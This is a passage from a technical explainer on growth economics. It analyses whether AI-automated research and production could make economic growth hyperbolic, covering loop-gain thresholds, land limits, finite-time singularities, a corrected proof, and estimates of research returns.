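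In the first row, machines and labour are *gross complements*, meaning that the scarcer of the two limits output however plentiful the other is. If every machine needs an operator, a factory with ten operators gains nothing from an eleventh machine. Output is then proportional to A × L, and capital grows only as fast as ideas, so capital does not amplify growth in production. Trammell and Korinek treat this as the natural model of an economy that automates its research but not its factories, farms and hospitals.

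One of Aghion and colleagues' examples fits this row. In it, labour and ideas produce all goods, machines do all the research, and λ is 1. They find a singularity for any φ above 0, which matches the condition λ > 1−φ.

If the inequality fails in this row, population growth still determines long-run growth, but its effect is larger. Without machine researchers, ideas grow at λ/(1−φ) times the rate of population growth. With them, Trammell and Korinek calculate, the multiple rises to λ/((1−φ) − λ). If r is one third, that is an increase from one third to one half. With population growth of 1% a year, ideas would then grow by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%, which is faster but far from a singularity.

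The second row uses the standard *Cobb-Douglas* production function, in which α stays at one third however many machines there are. Here, a second machine for the same operator still adds output, though less than the first did. This lowers the required r from 1 to two thirds.

In the last row, machines do everything, so α is 1 and output is A × K. Dividing by 1−α is impossible here because capital no longer settles at a fixed ratio to ideas. Even without new ideas, machines build more machines at a constant percentage rate. If ideas also arrive at a steady rate, Trammell and Korinek get double-exponential growth, with the stock of robots doubling in one year and tripling in the next.

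When machines also do the research, growth becomes hyperbolic no matter how hard ideas are to find. If capital grew at a constant rate, the growth rate of ideas would settle at r times that rate. But the growth rate of capital rises with A, so more ideas make capital grow faster, which in turn makes ideas grow faster. A small λ or a large 1−φ slows this feedback but can't make growth settle at a steady rate.

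Erdil and Besiroglu focus on this case, in which the economy can spend output to add AI workers that can do any human job. They expect d to be close to 1, mainly because a second copy of every factory and worker should double output, as in Romer's disk example. If d is 1, r + d is above 1 for any positive r.

They reach this result in stages. The simplest argument, which Davidson applies to the world before 1880, treats ideas as no harder to accumulate than machines. When Erdil and Besiroglu let ideas get harder to find but keep them in fixed proportion to machines, they can guarantee hyperbolic growth only if r is above 0.5, so an r of 0.32 is too low. But an economy has no reason to keep that proportion fixed, since it can accumulate machines faster than ideas when ideas are hard to find. Without the restriction, the condition becomes r + d > 1, which an r of 0.32 meets if d is above 0.68.

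Passing the threshold doesn't necessarily make the acceleration steep. With d at 1, λ at 1 and r at 0.32, the exponent in their floor on the growth rate is about 0.24, so a tenfold increase in output multiplies that floor by only about 1.7. In Roodman's fit to 12,000 years of output, the corresponding factor was about 3.5.

Growth can also become very fast without being hyperbolic. In a separate calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that there are no new ideas and that the economy invests its savings in machines and AI workers. At a saving rate of 20%, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker as productive as the average American costs less than about $15,000. Their rough estimate of the hardware cost in 2023 was also about $15,000, excluding any robot body. That estimate depends on how much computation the human brain performs, and if the brain performs ten times as much as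 they assumed, 30% growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. Even if the estimate is right, growth is exponential and settles at a high constant rate, because nothing in the calculation improves the machines.

The required r falls from 1 at the top of the table to nearly 0 at the bottom. Whether automated research makes growth hyperbolic may therefore depend less on how hard ideas are to find than on whether machines can also build, repair, transport and farm. An economy could also move from one row to the next over time. Trammell and Korinek suggest that automated research alone might give only a temporary burst of growth, but that the burst would bring forward the machines that can do the rest of the work. They think the acceleration could then become permanent in practice.

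All of this assumes that the economy saves a constant share of its output. But Trammell and Korinek show that a falling saving rate wouldn't normally restore steady growth, because returns on investment rise so fast in a fully automated economy that people who save even a little get richer at an accelerating rate. The exception is when savers, as they get richer, rapidly become unwilling to give up any consumption now for more later.

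### Land

Even a fully automated economy needs land, minerals and energy, which are in limited supply on Earth. Whether this limit restores steady growth depends on how important these resources are in production.

Suppose machines do all the work, and land enters the production function with an exponent of 0.05:

Y = A × K^0.95 × T^0.05

Doubling the machines without adding land now raises output by 93% rather than 100%. Without new ideas, this shortfall eventually stops growth. But with 1−α at 0.05, a 1% improvement in ideas still eventually leads to 20% more machines.

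If ideas grew at a constant rate, land would reduce output growth from double-exponential to exponential, though the rate would still be high. Trammell and Korinek note that automation would raise capital's exponent from about 0.33 to 0.95, so output would grow 20 times as fast as ideas instead of 1.5 times as fast. If ideas grew at 1% a year, output would grow at 20% a year.

If machines also do the research, the loop is strong enough to make growth hyperbolic again. The condition is λ/0.05 > 1−φ, so r only has to exceed 0.05. This is the same as Kremer's condition for farming societies, r > θ, with machines in place of people and a much smaller exponent on land. Machines would need to do only about a sixth of the research tasks, because with λ at 1 and 1−φ at 3.1, the condition is ξ > 0.155.

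The 5% figure comes from income data. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today and that the share isn't rising appreciably. They add that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu report that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. On that measure alone, output could grow more than sixtyfold without using land more efficiently.

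Land's share of income may not stay low in an economy a thousand times as large. The production function above keeps land's exponent at 0.05 forever, but if land and machines are gross complements, land's share rises as machines multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop the acceleration, and ask how soon. They estimate roughly a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold, based on how far growth has accelerated since the agricultural era and on the one bottleneck, population, that stopped it. They put the chance that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth substantially lower, partly because existing limits on land and energy leave so much room.

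The inequality can be used to estimate when the acceleration would end. With machines doing all the work, the loop gain is r divided by natural resources' share of income, so growth accelerates as long as that share stays below r. If r is 0.32, the share would have to rise from less than 5% to about 32% before growth began to slow. This is equivalent to Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68, because purchasable inputs would then account for the other 68% of income.

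What happens after that depends on whether research can increase the output from a given amount of resources. In Trammell and Korinek's model of this stage, output grows only as fast as the technology for using resources improves, and the condition for sustained growth is again the one in the first row of the table. If λ is below 1−φ, growth eventually slows even though machines do all the production and research. It could still accelerate for a substantial period before slowing.

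## Why would growth become infinite in finite time, and not merely faster?

If Γ is above 1, growth can't settle at a steady rate. That alone doesn't make growth infinite in finite time, because a growth rate can rise forever and still be finite on every date, as in double-exponential growth. A singularity occurs only if the rate rises quickly enough, and a model with a single variable shows how quickly.

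### One variable

Suppose that the growth rate of ideas depends only on how many ideas there are:

g = c × A^θ

Here c is a constant and θ is above 0. (This θ has nothing to do with the exponent on land in Kremer's model.) When ideas rise by 1%, their growth rate rises by θ%. Since ideas grow at the rate g, the growth rate itself grows at the rate θ × g, which means that

dg/dt = θ × g²

Starting from a growth rate of g0, the solution is

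g(t) = g0 / (1 − θ × g0 × t)

The denominator falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at t = 1/(θ × g0), the date of the singularity. The hyperbolic column in the first section's table uses θ = 1 and g0 = 2%, so it ends after 50 years.

If θ is 0.2 and growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity is 250 years away. Growth takes 125 years to reach 4% and 200 years to reach 10%. If growth instead starts at 110% a year, the continuous rate at which something triples annually, the singularity is about 4.5 years away with the same θ.

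The condition for a singularity, θ > 0, holds equally in both cases. It determines whether a singularity occurs, but the date also depends on the starting growth rate and the size of θ. The same is true of Γ > 1. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, for instance, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, which is much faster than the 2% growth of the American economy.

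The relevant starting rate is the one just after machines take over research. If automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight and λ were 1, the growth rate of ideas would jump from 2% to 20%, and the 250 years would shrink to 25.

A distant singularity may also have little bearing on the growth anyone would see. If θ is 0.2 and growth starts at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in ideas takes about 187 years and raises the growth rate only fourfold, to 8% a year. If the model stopped applying at that point, the economy would never have come close to explosive growth.

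### Acceleration without a singularity

In the 250-year example, the first doubling of ideas takes 32 years, and each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, so the equation fits infinitely many doublings into 250 years.

If the growth rate were instead proportional to the logarithm of the stock of ideas, A, growth would still accelerate without limit, but successive doubling times would shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up to infinity, so A would be finite on every date.

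Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general test. If dA/dt = f(A), then climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb from A0 to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite. It is finite when A grows at the rate A^(1+θ) for any positive θ, but infinite when the rate is A × log A, which gives double-exponential growth. A slightly faster rate is enough to produce a singularity, since raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes the integral finite.

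Ord argues that economists have overlooked the cases in this gap because they build their models from power functions. If f(A) is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in finite time, so choosing a power rules out faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite at every date. The criticism also applies to the inequality for Γ, which assumes that σ, α, ξ and φ stay constant however large the economy becomes. Over the limited range that data cover, a small power and a logarithm can look almost the same.

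Aghion and colleagues call a growth explosion *Type I* if the growth rate rises without bound but is always finite, and *Type II* if output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines make all the goods while ideas grow at a steady rate. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a signed review of their chapter, adds that Type I doesn't require steady growth in ideas. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of ideas falls towards zero, but the stock of ideas still rises without limit. This raises each machine's output, and with it the growth rate of the economy.

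A Type II model can be used without believing that output will become infinite. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, compare it to a coin spinning down on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin turns faster and faster and completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. A real coin also speeds up, until air drag and contact with the table stop it abruptly. Ord makes the related point that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting earlier than an exponential would, but that by then the quantity it describes may have grown by many orders of magnitude.

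### The error in Example 3

In the previous section's economy, capital and ideas feed each other. If Γ is above 1, both growth rates eventually rise, but the logarithm example shows that this doesn't guarantee a singularity. The rates must also rise quickly enough.

Aghion and colleagues first do this for an easier case, their Example 2, in which machines do all the research (with λ = 1) while labour and ideas make the goods. Leaving out constants and wear, the growth rates are

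g_A = K / A^(1−φ) and g_K = A / K

Multiplying the two growth rates cancels capital and leaves g_A × g_K = A^φ. Ideas eventually grow faster than capital in this economy, so g_A² exceeds A^φ, and g_A exceeds A^(φ/2). That bound is the growth rate in the one-variable equation with θ = φ/2, so ideas must reach infinity by a finite date.

Example 3 is the general case, in which machines do only part of the work in production and research. The product of the growth rates is now

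g_A × g_K = A^(σ+φ−1) × K^(ξ+α−1)

Capital no longer cancels. Aghion and colleagues again take the case in which ideas grow faster than capital, and replace the product with smaller and smaller expressions until only A is left. They add the exponents on A and write the total as Γ − 1. That would complete the proof, because Γ − 1 is positive whenever Γ exceeds 1.

But the exponents add up to σ + α + ξ + φ − 3. With σ = 1 and the other three at one half, Γ is 2, so the published exponent, Γ − 1, would be 1, while the correct sum is −1/2. A negative exponent makes the proof useless, because it shows only that the growth rate exceeds a bound that shrinks as ideas accumulate, so growth could still slow down. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, whereas Γ is a product of two ratios, so the sum could equal Γ − 1 only by coincidence.

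Trammell found the error and sent Jones a correct proof. Jones has written "This last step is wrong" beside the line in the copy of the chapter on his website, and credited Trammell. Trammell wrote the review for The Unjournal, an open peer-review project, and reports that work on it uncovered five mistakes in the chapter, in addition to five already corrected in a copy on one author's website. None of the mistakes known by then overturned the chapter's central conclusions. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with all of the reviewers' points.

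The correct proof was not trivial, and Jones suspected a simpler one existed. He used the problem as one of his tests of AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved it in December 2025, and Jones published the answer on 2 January 2026.

### The 2026 proof

The proof starts from the two equations of the previous section, with population constant:

dK/dt = s × A^σ × K^α − w × K

dA/dt = δ × K^ξ × A^φ

(Jones's note writes β for ξ, γ for Γ and δ for the rate of wear, w.) Each variable appears on the right-hand side of its own equation, as K^α in the first and A^φ in the second, which makes the feedback between them hard to see. ChatGPT's main step is to measure capital and ideas on new scales that remove these terms:

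k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ)

By the chain rule, dk/dt is (1−α) × K^(−α) × dK/dt. The factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the first equation, and A^(−φ) does the same in the second:

dk/dt = (1−α) × s × A^σ − (1−α) × w × k

da/dt = (1−φ) × δ × K^ξ

Now ideas drive capital and capital drives ideas. Writing A and K in terms of a and k, and ignoring wear for the moment, gives

dk/dt = c1 × a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

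da/dt = c2 × k^m, with m = ξ/(1−α)

where c1 and c2 are constants. The product m × n equals Γ. It has the same numerators and denominators as before, paired differently.

The next step is to eliminate k. The note does this by differentiating the second equation again, but dividing the first equation by the second is quicker and leads to the same relation:

c2 × k^m × dk = c1 × a^n × da

Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) eventually rises in proportion to a^(n+1). Putting this into the equation for da/dt leaves one variable:

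da/dt ≥ C × a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

C is another positive constant, and the inequality holds once a is large enough. The time a takes to reach infinity is then at most the integral of 1/(C × a^η), which is finite if η is above 1. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to mn > 1, the condition Γ > 1.

In the example with σ = 1 and the other parameters at one half, n is 2, m is 1 and η is 1.5. The growth rate of a is proportional to a^0.5. Since a is the square root of A, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^0.25, so the two-variable economy behaves like the one-variable model with θ = 0.25.

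Wear subtracts a term proportional to k from dk/dt, while investment adds a term proportional to a^n. Near the singularity, k rises like a^((n+1)/(m+1)), and this exponent is smaller than n exactly when mn > 1. In the example, k rises like a^1.5 and investment like a^2, so a hundredfold increase in a multiplies wear by 1,000 and investment by 10,000. Wear also can't stop the process before a becomes large, because ideas don't wear out in this model. Even a stagnant economy can maintain some machines, and those machines keep finding ideas.

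The substitution for capital fails if machines do all the work in production, because α is then 1 and K^(1−α) is always 1. But that case is easier. Without wear, capital grows at the rate s × A^σ, and a similar calculation shows that the growth rate of a rises at least in proportion to a^n. Since n is positive for any φ below 1, there is a singularity whenever machines contribute something to research. Trammell thinks the case where machines also do all the research could have been the chapter's headline result.

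### The last years before the singularity

One can find the shape of the path near the date of the singularity, T, by assuming that capital rises like (T−t)^(−p) and ideas like (T−t)^(−q), then choosing p and q so that both sides of each equation rise equally fast. Johansen and Sornette did this in 2001, 18 years before Example 3 appeared, for the case in which ideas act like additional labour (σ = 1−α). Their method gives the right threshold for that case, but it can't show that an economy must reach a singularity because it assumes one.

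For any σ, the same method gives

p = (1 − φ + σ)/D and q = (ξ + 1 − α)/D, with D = σξ − (1−α)(1−φ)

D is positive exactly when Γ is above 1. In the example, D is 0.25, so p is 6 and q is 4. Capital grows faster than ideas here, so the example belongs to the case that Aghion and colleagues left to the reader. Output equals A × K^0.5, so it rises like (T−t)^(−7), while capital rises like (T−t)^(−6).

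The growth rates are q, p and p+1, each divided by the number of years remaining. The table gives them for this example, with a saving rate of 20% and no depreciation.

| Years to singularity | Growth of ideas | Growth of capital | Growth of output | Capital, in years of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 400% | 600% | 700% | 0.033 |

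Capital falls further behind output as growth accelerates. Without depreciation, the ratio of capital to output equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate of capital, so faster growth lowers it. One year before the singularity, all the capital in the economy is worth only 12 days of output.

The derivation of Γ assumed that capital keeps pace with output, which gives the right threshold but the wrong date. Under that assumption, θ in the example would be (1−φ) × (Γ−1), or 0.5, and an economy whose ideas grow by 4% a year would be 50 years from its singularity. The true θ is 0.25, and the true wait is 100 years. The time it takes to accumulate machines doubles the wait, but can't prevent the singularity. (These equations put new ideas to use at once, and a fixed delay in each round of improvement would be a more serious obstacle.)

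Paying for research out of a yearly budget removes part of this lag. In the example, q falls from 4 to 3 and the wait is 75 years.

### At the threshold and below it

If Γ is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate even with a fixed population. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same in their version of the model when r + d = 1. The saving rate then affects long-run growth, unlike in the standard model with human researchers. For example, if σ, α, ξ and φ are all one half, the long-run growth rate without wear is proportional to the square root of the saving rate. Raising the saving rate from 20% to 40% would therefore make the long-run growth rate 41% higher.

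If Γ is below 1 and population is constant, growth slows. The ratio of capital to output settles, and the one-variable formula applies with a negative θ, equal to (1−φ) × (Γ−1). The denominator rises instead of falling, so the growth rate declines towards zero but never reaches it. Trammell and Korinek describe this as growth that follows a power of time. With r at 0.32, α at one third and λ at 1, Γ is 0.48, and ideas eventually rise like t^0.62 if machines do all the research, compared with t^0.32 if the number of human researchers is fixed. Over a long period in which t quadruples, ideas increase about 2.3-fold in the first case and 1.6-fold in the second.

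Population growth changes this because it keeps adding to the loop from outside. This is why the growth rate of ideas rises from a third to a half of population growth in Trammell and Korinek's example of automated research without automated production, where Γ equals r and r is one third. Population growth of 1% raises output and the stock of machines by 1%, which adds 1/3% to ideas. Further trips around the loop add 1/9%, 1/27% and so on, bringing the total to 1/2%.

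Ideas eventually grow at r/(1−r) times the rate of population growth, a multiple that becomes very large as r approaches 1. If r were 0.9, population growth of 1% a year would eventually produce 9% annual growth in ideas. This growth would still be exponential because r is below the threshold of 1, but it would be far faster than any in the American record.

An economy slightly above the threshold can accelerate very slowly. With a constant population, a θ of 0.01 and a starting growth rate of 2%, the singularity is 5,000 years away. If θ is −0.01 instead, growth takes the same 5,000 years to fall from 2% to 1%. After a century, the two economies would be growing at 2.04% and 1.96% a year.

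## How large are the returns to research, and do they meet the condition?

If ideas raise the productivity of all inputs equally and machines do all the research, the loop gain is

Γ = r / (1−α)

Labour's share of income, 1−α, is between 60% and two thirds. At 60%, growth is hyperbolic if r exceeds 0.6. Estimates of r for the American economy run from about 0.25 to about 1.1, so whether the condition is met depends on which estimate is most accurate.

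### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a steady path, ideas grow at r times the rate of research effort, so r is the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and apply it to data from Bloom and colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

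The ratio doesn't determine λ and φ separately. Suppose one economy has λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, and another has λ = 0.5 and 1−φ = 1.55. Both have an r of 0.32, so if research effort grows by 4% a year, ideas grow by 1.3% a year in both. Telling them apart would take a sudden change in research effort. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, idea growth would double in the first economy and rise by only 41% in the second, where the increase would also fade more slowly.

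American history has few changes of that kind. In logarithms, the idea production function is

ln g_A = ln δ + λ × ln R − (1−φ) × ln A

A regression can estimate both exponents only if R and A sometimes move separately. In the US data, their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations are therefore about as informative about the separate exponents as three observations of unrelated series would be. Two meta-analyses they cite find fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs but only weak ones to adding ideas, which suggests that λ is well below 1 and φ is not far below 1.

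This hardly matters for the threshold, because only r enters the condition when machines do all the research. But halving both λ and 1−φ makes the economy accelerate half as fast at the same Γ.

The naive method can also be very inaccurate when growth isn't steady. For the frozen research force in the first section, it would give an infinite r instead of 0.32.

### The American economy as a whole

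Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property, which includes research and software, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives an approximate number of researchers, so higher salaries don't count as more research. Their r of 0.32 comes from a variant of the naive method and is close to the simple ratio.

Erdil and colleagues fit a model with random shocks to the same data and get an r of 0.25. The standard error is 0.06, but only after they exclude the resampled data sets in which more research appeared to slow progress. Their separate estimates of λ, at 1.3 (standard error 0.8), and 1−φ, at 5.4 (standard error 2.5), are far less precise.

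With errors that large, the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity. The p-value for the hypothesis that λ is zero is 0.13, which isn't significant by any usual standard. There are other good reasons to believe that more researchers caused American growth, since inventions such as the transistor required researchers. But the spending series may leave out much of the research that mattered and include a lot that didn't, in which case the 0.32 could be too high or too low.

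Productivity is also hard to measure, because economists infer it from the growth left after they account for capital and labour. For China after 1978, one study estimates productivity growth at 3.6% a year and another at roughly zero, mainly because they use different series for total output. American output data are much less controversial, but it is unclear how much of the leftover growth comes from ideas. Jones, for example, attributes 0.3 of his 1.3 percentage points of leftover growth to a better use of people and resources. Removing the same proportion from Bloom and colleagues' figure would lower r from 0.32 to about 0.25.

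The loop gain also depends on what the productivity series measures. If the series treated better ideas like extra labour, the loop gain would be only 0.32. Trammell and Korinek put the growth of labour-augmenting technology in rich countries at about 2% a year. With labour's share at 60%, that equals 1.2% a year in total factor productivity, which treats better ideas as multiplying all inputs. The 1.41% in Bloom and colleagues' series is much closer to 1.2% than to 2%, and Erdil and colleagues describe the series as total factor productivity. The factor 1/(1−α) therefore most likely belongs in the calculation, which makes the loop gain 0.32/0.6, or 0.53.

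### Are ideas harder to find, or researchers less able?

Average research ability may have fallen as research expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that researchers rose from 0.6% of the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most able people were already doing research in 1960, the newcomers were less able on average, and the number of researchers grew faster than total research ability. Part of the apparent decline in research productivity would then be due to lower average ability rather than to ideas becoming harder to find.

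Bloom and colleagues divide total spending by average earnings, but this doesn't solve the problem. A weaker researcher earns less, so that person still counts as one full researcher.

Nobody records research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people differ in ability and decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Two patterns in the data determine how strongly ability affects those choices:

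- As college graduates went from about 10% of the labour force to 37%, their earnings became much more unequal. The model takes this as a sign that the additional graduates were less able than the earlier ones.
- Researchers who are about to leave research earn about 8% less than those who stay, which suggests that the people on the margin of the profession are weaker than its average member.

In the model, average research ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the fall comes from more people going to college. A smaller share of graduates went into research, which slightly raised average ability.

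To get φ, Ekerdt and Wu set λ to 1 and use growth of 2.6% a year in the number of researchers and 1.5% in productivity. Without a correction for ability, 1−φ is about 1.72 and r is 0.58. A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year, so ability-adjusted research effort grew by only 1.4% a year. That lowers 1−φ to 0.93 and raises r to 1.08. (They also quote a yearly fall of 0.86%, which is the total divided by 57, but their φ matches the compound rate.)

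The correction nearly doubles r, but several of the inputs are uncertain. In the model, the entire rise in graduates' earnings inequality comes from the wider range of ability. Inequality may have risen for other reasons too. If only half of the estimated fall in ability is real, r is about 0.75. The same paper also reports a sixfold increase in the number of researchers, which is 3.1% a year rather than 2.6%. At that rate, r is 0.48 before the correction and 0.76 after it.

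Outside evidence gives some support to the fall in ability. Earlier work by the economists Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee implies that graduates' wage advantage would be around 30% larger if their average ability hadn't declined between 1960 and 2000, and the model gives 32%. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the period to 2021 and find a fall of 52.6%, again about 1.2% a year. They also compare scores on a military aptitude test in two surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more varied scores, while other workers' scores barely changed.

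The appendix also reports that inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received a little over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. This evidence is weaker, since later inventors might do worse because each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. That would be a genuine case of ideas getting harder to find, so it would belong in 1−φ.

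### Which estimates pass?

The table applies the inequality with labour's share at 60%. The last column gives the proportion of workers' current tasks in production that machines would also have to take over before growth became hyperbolic. For an r of 0.32, labour's share would have to fall from 0.60 to 0.32, a reduction of 47%. (This assumes that labour's share falls in proportion to its tasks and that plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work.)

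| Estimate for the US economy | r | Γ | Production tasks still to automate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues, model with shocks | 0.25 | 0.42 | 58% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, no correction for ability | 0.58 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Ekerdt and Wu, corrected | 1.08 | 1.8 | none |

On the first two estimates, automating research alone clearly doesn't meet the condition. The third estimate falls just short of the threshold. On the fourth, the condition would be met even if machines did only 56% of research tasks.

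The correction multiplies r by 1.85, but applying the same factor to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 would wrongly give 0.59, almost exactly at the threshold. Falling ability subtracts percentage points from the growth of research effort, and 1.2 points matter less when effort grows quickly. Subtracting them from the 5.15% in the naive calculation raises r only from 0.27 to 0.36, for a loop gain of 0.6.

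The choice of starting year accounts for much of the remaining gap. Ekerdt and Wu find that their count of researchers has followed a path similar to Bloom and colleagues' since 1960. If so, the much faster average growth since 1948 must come largely from the first dozen years, when research was expanding from a small base. It is debatable whether those years are a guide to the returns to research today. Leaving them out makes the estimates more favourable to the loop, but researchers' ability probably changed in those years too, and nobody has measured by how much.

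Studies that use other methods disagree even more. Ekerdt and Wu list values of φ from earlier work that range from −19 to 0.88, which correspond to r values of 0.05 and 8.3 when λ is 1. The highest value comes from a study of Germany after the Second World War, when expelled populations arrived in large numbers. A shock like that is a better test of cause and effect than two smooth trends, but the study covers only one country in very unusual circumstances.

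Overall, the conventional data suggest the loop is too weak on its own. The ability-adjusted estimate is a serious reason to doubt this, mainly because machines wouldn't have the problem it corrects for.

### The objection from falling research productivity

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing research productivity makes sustained acceleration implausible. If each improvement takes more work than the last, progress should slow down even when a machine is improving technology, including itself.

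The inequality already includes diminishing returns, through the term 1−φ, and compares them with the research that added output can buy. With labour's share at 60%, 1% more ideas eventually raises output enough to buy about 1.7% more machines. On Bloom and colleagues' estimate, research effort must then rise by 3.1% to keep the growth rate from falling. The extra machines provide only about half of that, so Thorstad's conclusion holds for automated research alone. On the ability-adjusted estimate, effort has to rise by only 0.93%, so growth accelerates.

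Research productivity falls in both cases, and it would keep falling during a hyperbolic acceleration if φ is below 1. Evidence that an additional researcher achieves less now than in 1960 therefore can't show whether the condition is met unless it also shows how much less.

It is harder to tell whether the acceleration would be sustained. A sustained acceleration would need many doublings of productivity, and 1−φ could rise along the way as the easier ideas in every field ran out. The economy-wide data don't cover enough progress to show whether it would, because American productivity rose only about two and a half times from 1948 to 2014, little more than one doubling.

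### Chips and software

Individual technologies have improved much more than the economy as a whole. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1−φ is 0.2 for chips, so r is 5 when λ is 1. That means research effort grew by about 7% a year to produce the 35%. Research productivity fell by a large factor over that time, but the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about 20 times.

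The most detailed estimate for software comes from Stockfish, a chess program whose development is public. Using 255 observations from 2013 to 2024, Erdil and colleagues measure its progress by how much less computation each version needs to reach the same playing strength. They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the developers' shared platform. Effort grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. The full model gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

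Computer chess is a rare case in which the data can separate λ from 1−φ, because testing rose and fell while the program improved. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for 1−φ. At that λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%. The link between effort and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), unlike in the data for the whole economy. But developers may test more when they have promising ideas, in which case some of the progress attributed to testing would be due to the ideas.

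For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues have only one figure for total progress in each field. They measure research effort by the number of people who have published papers on the subject, and combine the data with a deliberately vague starting assumption, in which r has a median of 1 and could easily be 0.03 or 37.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r (median) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
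| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical constraints) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but the ranges are wide and some of the data are crude. For instance, the two-year figure for SAT solvers is based on the usual doubling time for hardware and a remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

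Later work relies on these estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a default r of 1.25 for AI software. It sets λ to 0.4, which makes 1−φ equal to 0.32. (This is unrelated to Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32.) The value of r is better supported than that of 1−φ, for which the model allows about a factor of ten of uncertainty.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on large language models. One analysis of the years 2012 to 2023 found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Another found that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 6 months. At that pace,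 r would be below 1 only if research effort grew more than fourfold every year, and Forethought concludes that it has probably grown more slowly.

The 5 for chips and the figures for software matter for narrower loops, in which AI improves its own hardware or software, and those loops have their own thresholds. These figures don't belong in the inequality for the whole economy, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't double the output of farms and hospitals, and the economy-wide r already includes whatever chips have contributed to productivity.

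### From human researchers to machines

Every estimate of r for the whole economy is based on research that people did. Machines could differ from human researchers in ways that change r, though some of the most discussed differences don't affect it.

Suppose AI developers build a system as good as the best living researcher and run a million copies. Research effort would jump, and growth with it. But the one-off improvement in quality can't move an economy across the threshold, because it multiplies the constant δ and leaves r unchanged. The equal ability of the copies could, because people expand research by recruiting less able researchers, while the millionth copy is as able as the first. For an economy that copies its researchers, the estimate that removes the effect of falling ability (1.08) is therefore a better guide than the one that includes it (0.58).

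A million copies of one AI researcher may pursue the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower λ. Human researchers at least differ in background and temperament. The chess data are relevant because the effort they count is tests run by computers. These tests are plentiful and interchangeable, and their λ is only 0.39. The λ for AI researchers could well be higher because they can choose their own experiments, but the chess result is a reason not to assume that λ is 1.

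A laboratory that doubles its hardware can also train a larger system instead of running twice as many, whereas two human researchers can't merge into one who is more capable than either. λ for human research therefore measures only the gain from adding people, while a buyer of machines can choose whichever option yields more. Forethought notes that AI companies already use gains in training efficiency both to make existing abilities cheaper and to build more capable systems.

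This choice also affects how one measures progress in AI. Efficiency estimates measure how much less computation an old ability needs, but Forethought argues that most of the recent value of AI has come from new abilities. If so, the estimates of software progress and of r are too low.

Counting computing power as a research input lowers the software estimates. AI researchers run experiments on computers, and Erdil and colleagues warn that counting only researchers misses the contribution of additional computing power. Suppose software efficiency grows by 140% a year, the number of researchers by 50% and their computing power by 150%. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in researchers gives an r of 2.8. If people and computers matter equally, total effort grows by about 100% a year and r is 1.4. The second figure is the right one for a loop in which output buys both researchers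 and computing power.

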